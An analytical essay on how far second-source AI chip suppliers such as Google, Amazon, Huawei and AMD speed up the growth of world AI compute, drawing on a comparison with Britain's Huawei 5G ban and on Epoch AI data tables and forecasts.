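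Chinese buyers pay high prices for scarce Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university paid 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) per H200 in October 2026, and that one price quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year.

Domestic chips cost more to run because they use more power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, three times as much as in a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, but that is the same $38 billion per gigawatt as its general estimate, so it probably isn't based on what Huawei paid.

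### British 5G after Huawei

British operators bought most of their 5G equipment from Huawei, Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. In January 2020, the British government limited Huawei to 35% of the less sensitive parts of each network. In May, the US made it much harder for Huawei to obtain chips, and British security officials concluded they could no longer be confident in its products. In July, the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

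Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament he expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion in total. He estimated that the January limit would cause a year of that delay and cost up to £1 billion. The purchase ban would add another year and up to £500 million, and removing installed equipment would add hundreds of millions more.

Coverage nevertheless grew quickly. The regulator Ofcom found that the share of homes and businesses with outdoor 5G coverage from at least one operator rose from 42–57% in 2021 to 67–77% in 2022 and 85–93% in 2023. The ranges reflect different levels of confidence that a phone will get a signal. The government had aimed to cover most of the population by 2027 and reached that target about five years early.

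Dowden's estimate could still be right, because coverage might have grown even faster with Huawei. As a rough comparison, O2 had bought little from Huawei but did not pull ahead of EE, which had bought a lot and still covered half the population by 2022. Coverage is also a weak measure of quality. Most early 5G ran partly on 4G equipment, and no British operator launched a full "standalone" 5G service for consumers until 2023, three years after T-Mobile in the US. Planning rules and low profits probably contributed to that delay, so it is hard to say how much of it the ban caused.

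The cost seems to have been manageable for large operators. BT, which owns EE, estimated it at £500 million over five years, or about 2% of its capital spending. For the industry, £2 billion over seven years would be about a seventh of what mobile operators normally invest. That money mostly paid to replace equipment that still worked, so the ban redirected investment more than it reduced the total. The full cost won't be known until after the 2027 deadline, and BT had already missed an earlier deadline for part of its 2G and 3G traffic.

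Replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE proved much more expensive than expected for small American operators. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to help them. The Federal Communications Commission then found that the approved projects would cost $4.98 billion, and Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion only in December 2024. Some operators had to delay the work while they waited for the money.

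There is little sign that Ericsson used Huawei's absence to raise prices for long. Its gross margin rose from about 41% in 2020 to over 43% in 2021, but was below 40% in 2023. Britain is a small part of its business, so a moderate price increase there would not show up in these figures. Customers' bills are also a poor guide. Several operators raised them by more than 14% in 2023, but their contracts tied prices to inflation.

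The ban also helped one new supplier get started. Vodafone chose Samsung to equip many of the 2,500 sites in Wales and south-west England where it was replacing Huawei. Ericsson and Nokia took most of the other business.

### Why the alternatives did better in Britain

Ericsson and Nokia already made equipment that British operators used, and they didn't depend on Huawei's factories or on parts that the government had also banned. Common standards let phones work with any supplier's network. Early 5G radios usually had to come from the same company as the 4G equipment on the mast, so operators often replaced both, which was the hardest part. They had seven years to make the change, and Huawei's equipment kept working in the meantime.

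Huawei's AI chips had none of these advantages. Customers had to rewrite software, and the US restricted the memory and tools Huawei needed to make more chips. Four years after the first controls, Chinese designers could make about a twentieth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Their customers kept growing partly by finding other ways to use Nvidia's chips.

### Why removing a supplier isn't the reverse of adding one

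We can't use China's losses to estimate how much compute a new supplier would add elsewhere. Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips, and the main supplier makes 80 of them while a smaller one makes 20. Buyers would lose 80 chips if a government cut them off from the main supplier and its memory, but they would gain none if a third supplier entered and drew on the same memory.

Cutting off the main supplier also forces every customer to switch, even when switching makes no financial sense. When a new supplier enters the market, only buyers who expect to gain need to switch. A company that needs 1,000 chips can ignore AMD and keep using Nvidia, but a similar company in China may have to pay for new software or go without the chips.

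When the main supplier is cut off, the remaining suppliers gain customers without having to compete with it. Huawei can expand knowing that Alibaba and Tencent have few legal alternatives, and their orders also give CXMT a reason to build memory plants. AMD, which still has to compete with Nvidia, has to offer its customers shares to get a comparable commitment. But Huawei is also under less pressure than AMD to match Nvidia on price or quality, because AMD can lose an order to Nvidia at any time.

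## How much second sources change the growth of compute

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about six-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At today's rate, even a large one-off gain in compute equals only a few months of growth. Chips designed by companies other than Nvidia provided about 35% of the AI compute sold from 2022 to late 2025. Without them, the world would probably have reached the same total less than three months later, because Nvidia would have used much of the same memory and packaging for its own chips.

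### How fast compute is growing

The 2.5-fold rate is for sales of new chips, and the total stock has grown slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

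The result depends on the starting year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate covered sales since 2022, including the surge of 2023, and put growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Those data stop at the end of July 2026, before Nvidia had booked any sales of its Rubin chips. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the next quarter, and each Rubin chip counts for much more compute than a B300, so the next estimates may be higher.

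Compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, dividing by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 68% a year, close to the 70% annual growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending. A second supplier can raise the growth rate of compute only by making spending or performance per dollar rise faster. Performance per dollar improves in bursts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

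### The largest data centres and training runs

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than world sales have grown. Announced plans point to a slowdown. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but at the old pace the record would be about 6 million by then. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months means doubling about every 11 months. A company could still announce a larger site, but would have to build it quickly.

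Training compute for the leading language models has grown even faster, by about five-fold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and later models have probably used more, but the labs disclose little about them. Colossus 2, from the same company as Grok 4, could perform about 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, 20 times as many as Grok 4 needed. The size of the largest run therefore depends on how labs choose to use their chips as well as how many they have.

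Training compute can grow faster than the world's total compute partly because labs have been training for longer. The length of a leading run has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This can't continue for long, because chips and methods improve during a run, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that the leading labs will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from five-fold to about 3.6-fold.

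The leading labs have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold, according to Epoch AI. The two companies together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of room to grow. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production does.

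Training compute can also grow more slowly than a lab's total compute. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research and training in 2024 than in 2025, when it used about half to serve customers. Epoch AI notes that most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs use these experiments to find the best training recipes. A lab that gets 23% more chips may therefore run more experiments, or serve more customers, without training a larger model.

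Second sources may affect individual labs' compute more than the world's total. The TPUs and Trainium chips that Anthropic uses, for example, may have added little to the world's compute but given Anthropic a larger share of it.

### Growth by chip designer

The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales data shows how much each designer contributed to growth over one year. The table gives quarterly sales in H100-equivalents.

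| Designer | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.9-fold | 61% |
| Google | 183,000 | 796,000 | 4.4-fold | 24% |
| Amazon | 132,000 | 388,000 | 2.9-fold | 10% |
| Huawei | 45,000 | 132,000 | 2.9-fold | 3% |
| AMD | 169,000 | 203,000 | 1.2-fold | 1% |
| Total | 1,361,000 | 3,892,000 | 2.9-fold | 100% |

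Correcting the overestimate of Trainium2 numbers would lower Amazon's share of the increase to about 5% and raise Nvidia's to 64%. Later figures fit that correction. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists only 221,000 H100-equivalents for Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, and puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the total.

Nvidia's sales grew at almost exactly the same rate as all designers' combined sales. The other designers added to the total but didn't make it grow faster, because AMD's slow growth offset Google's rapid growth. Google may also have stopped growing faster than the total. Its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 2.5 times those of a year earlier, which matches the recent worldwide growth rate.

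Removing Nvidia's rivals would have reduced growth by less than 39%, because some of their customers would have bought Nvidia chips instead. Google needed compute for Search, YouTube and Gemini, so without TPUs it would have bought more from Nvidia. Those chips would have cost more, but Nvidia could have made them with the memory and packaging that went into TPUs. Huawei grew largely because of restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China, so many of its chips replaced Nvidia chips that Chinese companies would have preferred.

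The same table could also understate how much the rivals contributed. Nvidia might have released Blackwell later, or charged more for it, if Google and Amazon had not been designing their own chips. Any compute that Nvidia added in response to competition is counted as Nvidia's in the table.

### An illustrative estimate in months

To compare these possibilities, it helps to convert each difference in compute into months of growth:

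months = 12 × ln(larger amount ÷ smaller amount) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

For example, if Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 60%, as in the earlier case, compute would cost 19% less and a fixed budget would buy 23% more. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that increase equals 12 × ln(1.23) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 2.7 months of growth.

The other cases in the table cover what would have happened if the 35% of compute from other designers had never existed. All of them are illustrations, and the last three columns show how the results depend on the growth rate.

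| Illustrative case | Difference in compute | Months at 2-fold growth | Months at 2.5-fold growth | Months at 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition cuts the cost of compute by 19%, and budgets stay the same | 23% more | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Rivals' chips never existed, and nothing replaced them | 35% less | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Rivals' chips never existed, and Nvidia replaced half their compute | 17.5% less | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
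| Rivals' chips never existed, and Nvidia replaced all their compute | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of 5.6 months is close to an upper limit on what the rivals' own chips have added, because it assumes that without those chips Google would have left its data centres empty and the memory would have gone unused.

The 2025 data on components allow a better guess at how much of its rivals' compute Nvidia would have replaced. Google, Amazon and AMD used about 21% of the world's high-bandwidth memory that year and produced about 32% of the compute, while Nvidia used 69% of the memory and produced about 64% of the compute. If Nvidia had also used its rivals' memory, at its own average efficiency, it would have produced another 19 or 20 percentage points of compute. Without the three companies, the total would therefore have been about 12% lower, which is a little under two months of growth.

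If packaging was the limit, however, the loss of compute would have been close to zero. The same three companies used about 29% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and Nvidia used 59%, so Nvidia could have made almost as much compute with its rivals' capacity as they did.

Even the two-month figure is probably too high for useful compute, because much of it comes from Google's v6e, a chip with little memory for its peak speed. But the calculation leaves out any memory plants that the rivals' orders helped to pay for, as well as Nvidia's response to competition, which could matter more than the chips themselves. Neither effect has been measured well, so "less than three months" is a judgement that includes some allowance for both.

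The record for the largest single site gives a rough check on how much second sources speed up growth. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips, set the record three times between June 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft or Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, had a larger site almost four months later the first time and a little over two months later the other times. Without New Carlisle, sites at least that large would have appeared two to four months later. But Amazon might have filled the same buildings with Nvidia chips, so the effect of second sources could be smaller.

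Other changes can bring compute into use just as many months earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, according to Epoch AI. By late 2025 it needed only weeks. If the whole industry made the same improvement, the effect on timing would be about the same as that of a 19% cost cut, with no change in who supplies the chips.

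### A one-time gain or faster growth

A 19% cost cut has a level effect, meaning that it raises compute once, by 23%, and growth then continues at the old rate. A growth effect makes compute multiply faster every year. The table compares the 23% gain with an increase in yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold, starting from yearly sales of 100 units.

| | Now | After one year | After three years | After five years |
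|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 250 | 1,560 | 9,770 |
| Level effect: 23% more at once | 123 | 308 | 1,920 | 12,000 |
| Growth effect: 2.7-fold a year | 100 | 270 | 1,970 | 14,300 |

The effect of second sources on growth starts out smaller, but it gives 26% more compute after three years and 47% more after five. It moves the industry about one month further ahead each year.

A one-time gain in compute can look like a lasting rise in the growth rate if it is spread over several years. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 60% over three years, compute would grow almost 2.7-fold a year during that period. Growth would then return to 2.5-fold a year, because margins can't keep falling. Even if the margin fell to zero, which no company could survive for long, the cost of compute would fall by 37.5% when chips make up half of it. A fixed budget would then buy 60% more compute, equal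 to about six months' growth.

A change from 2.5 to 2.7 would also be hard to detect. The older estimate had a 90% range from 2.7 to 4.1 even with almost four years of data, and a new generation of Nvidia chips can move sales by much more than 8% in one quarter.

### What faster growth would require

If budgets keep growing at the same rate, performance per dollar would have to rise by 61% a year instead of 49% for compute to grow 2.7-fold a year. Performance per dollar would then double about every 17 months instead of every 21. Competition could bring this about if it made Nvidia, Google and the others release better chips more often for many years. A single early release would only be another one-time increase in the level of compute, without a lasting change in its growth rate.

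Alternatively, spending could grow by 81% a year instead of 68%. That is difficult when the largest companies already spend more than their operating cash flow. Suppliers can help by bringing in outside lenders. Broadcom has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure planned for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion, which closed in June 2026, is for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project already under way. The money adds to total spending if these lenders would not otherwise have paid for Nvidia systems. But the additional funding would have to increase every year to raise the growth rate, and borrowers would have to earn enough to repay it.

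A second chip supplier can speed up compute growth only if memory, packaging and power keep up. While memory is the limit, faster growth would require the second supplier to bring about new memory plants, or more compute per gigabyte, year after year.

If the extra growth came entirely from the rivals while Nvidia's sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rivals would have to grow about three-fold a year from a starting share of 35% of sales. After three years they would have nearly half the market. Google's TPU shipments have recently been growing 2.5-fold, which is short of the three-fold growth required.

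The rivals have large orders from 2027. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Hock Tan lists another five gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic beginning that year. OpenAI has a contractual commitment for 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, and Meta expects to deploy three gigawatts through the end of 2028. If Broadcom's 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic arrived evenly between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, they would add about eight gigawatts a year, roughly half of the 17 gigawatts that Nvidia's customers may need for the chips it expects to sell in the year to January 2028. AMD's orders would add more. These plans are large enough for the rivals to keep or perhaps increase their market share, but Nvidia and its rivals can't all carry out their plans if memory stays scarce.

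### What the forecasts assumed

Published forecasts disagree about what will limit compute. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, extended existing trends in compute, power and training data, and found that each possible bottleneck it examined to growth in training could probably be overcome. It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection.

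A May 2026 forecast from Epoch AI treats money as the main limit on compute growth. It assumes that AI spending grows about 70% a year and that chip performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, and concludes that world compute will grow by a factor of two to three each year. The latest data show growth of 2.5 times a year, in the middle of that range. Multiplying the assumed rates gives only 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3), but using the more recent estimate of 49% for performance per dollar gives 2.5.

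According to the same analysis, the outlook is less favorable for the leading labs. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, four-fold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

Neither forecast needs a separate estimate of competition between chip suppliers. Past competition has already affected spending and chip prices, so a forecast that extends those trends includes some of its effect. Adding 23% to such a forecast because Google now sells TPUs could count the same effect twice. An adjustment makes sense only if competition becomes stronger than it was during the years the trend covers.

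Other forecasts from 2026 put more weight on physical supply. Epoch AI predicted that memory would remain the bottleneck through 2027, and so far it has been right. It also warned that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for AI agents that work with long texts. It expected access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Rising GPU rents and businesses' move to cheaper models both fit that forecast. But Epoch AI later found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak compute.

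Forecasts of chip revenue have been too low. In January 2026, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecast that the market for AI processors and accelerators would pass $500 billion in 2028, a year earlier than it had previously expected, with both GPUs and custom chips contributing. By November, Nvidia's forecast implied revenue of about $740 billion in the year to January 2028. If data centres provide 92% of this and networking keeps its usual share, Nvidia's computing products alone would bring in about $550 billion to $580 billion. That figure includes some server equipment, so it isn't exactly comparable with TechInsights' forecast.

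A revenue forecast is also a poor test of whether competition increases compute, because a price war can lower revenue while customers buy more chips.

Forecasts for individual sites are easier to check. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and by early November its estimate was 1.5 million. Forecasts of training runs are harder to check because labs now publish so little about training. The first notable model above 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A low count could mean that labs had trained fewer large models or that they had disclosed less.

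### Measurements that would change the estimate

Better data on a few points could move the estimate by a month or more:

- **Memory use by chip designer in 2026.** Rubin and the newest TPUs have changed how much compute a gigabyte of memory supports. If Google still gets much more useful compute from its memory than Nvidia does, second sources add more than the estimate suggests.
- **Who pays for new memory plants.** Contracts that show Google, Amazon or AMD paying for production lines that memory makers would not otherwise have built would raise the estimate. They would also be the best evidence for a growth effect.
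- **Nvidia's margin after the shortage.** A fall towards 60% while memory prices were steady or falling would suggest that competition was lowering the cost of compute. If the margin went back to 75%, the 2.7-month case would look unlikely.
- **Useful work by designer.** In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and the links between chips, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes. Sales by designer on this measure would show whether the rivals' 35% share overstates what they contribute.
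- **Chips in operation.** About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. If the rivals' chips take longer than Nvidia's to put into service, their contribution is smaller than their sales imply.
- **Prices and volumes outside Nvidia.** Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. For TPUs, the prices that outside customers pay would show how much of Google's cost advantage reaches them.
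- **Training by chip type.** If the leading labs disclosed how much of their training ran on each supplier's chips, it would be possible to estimate the effect on training compute directly. For now, the estimate in months applies only to the world total.
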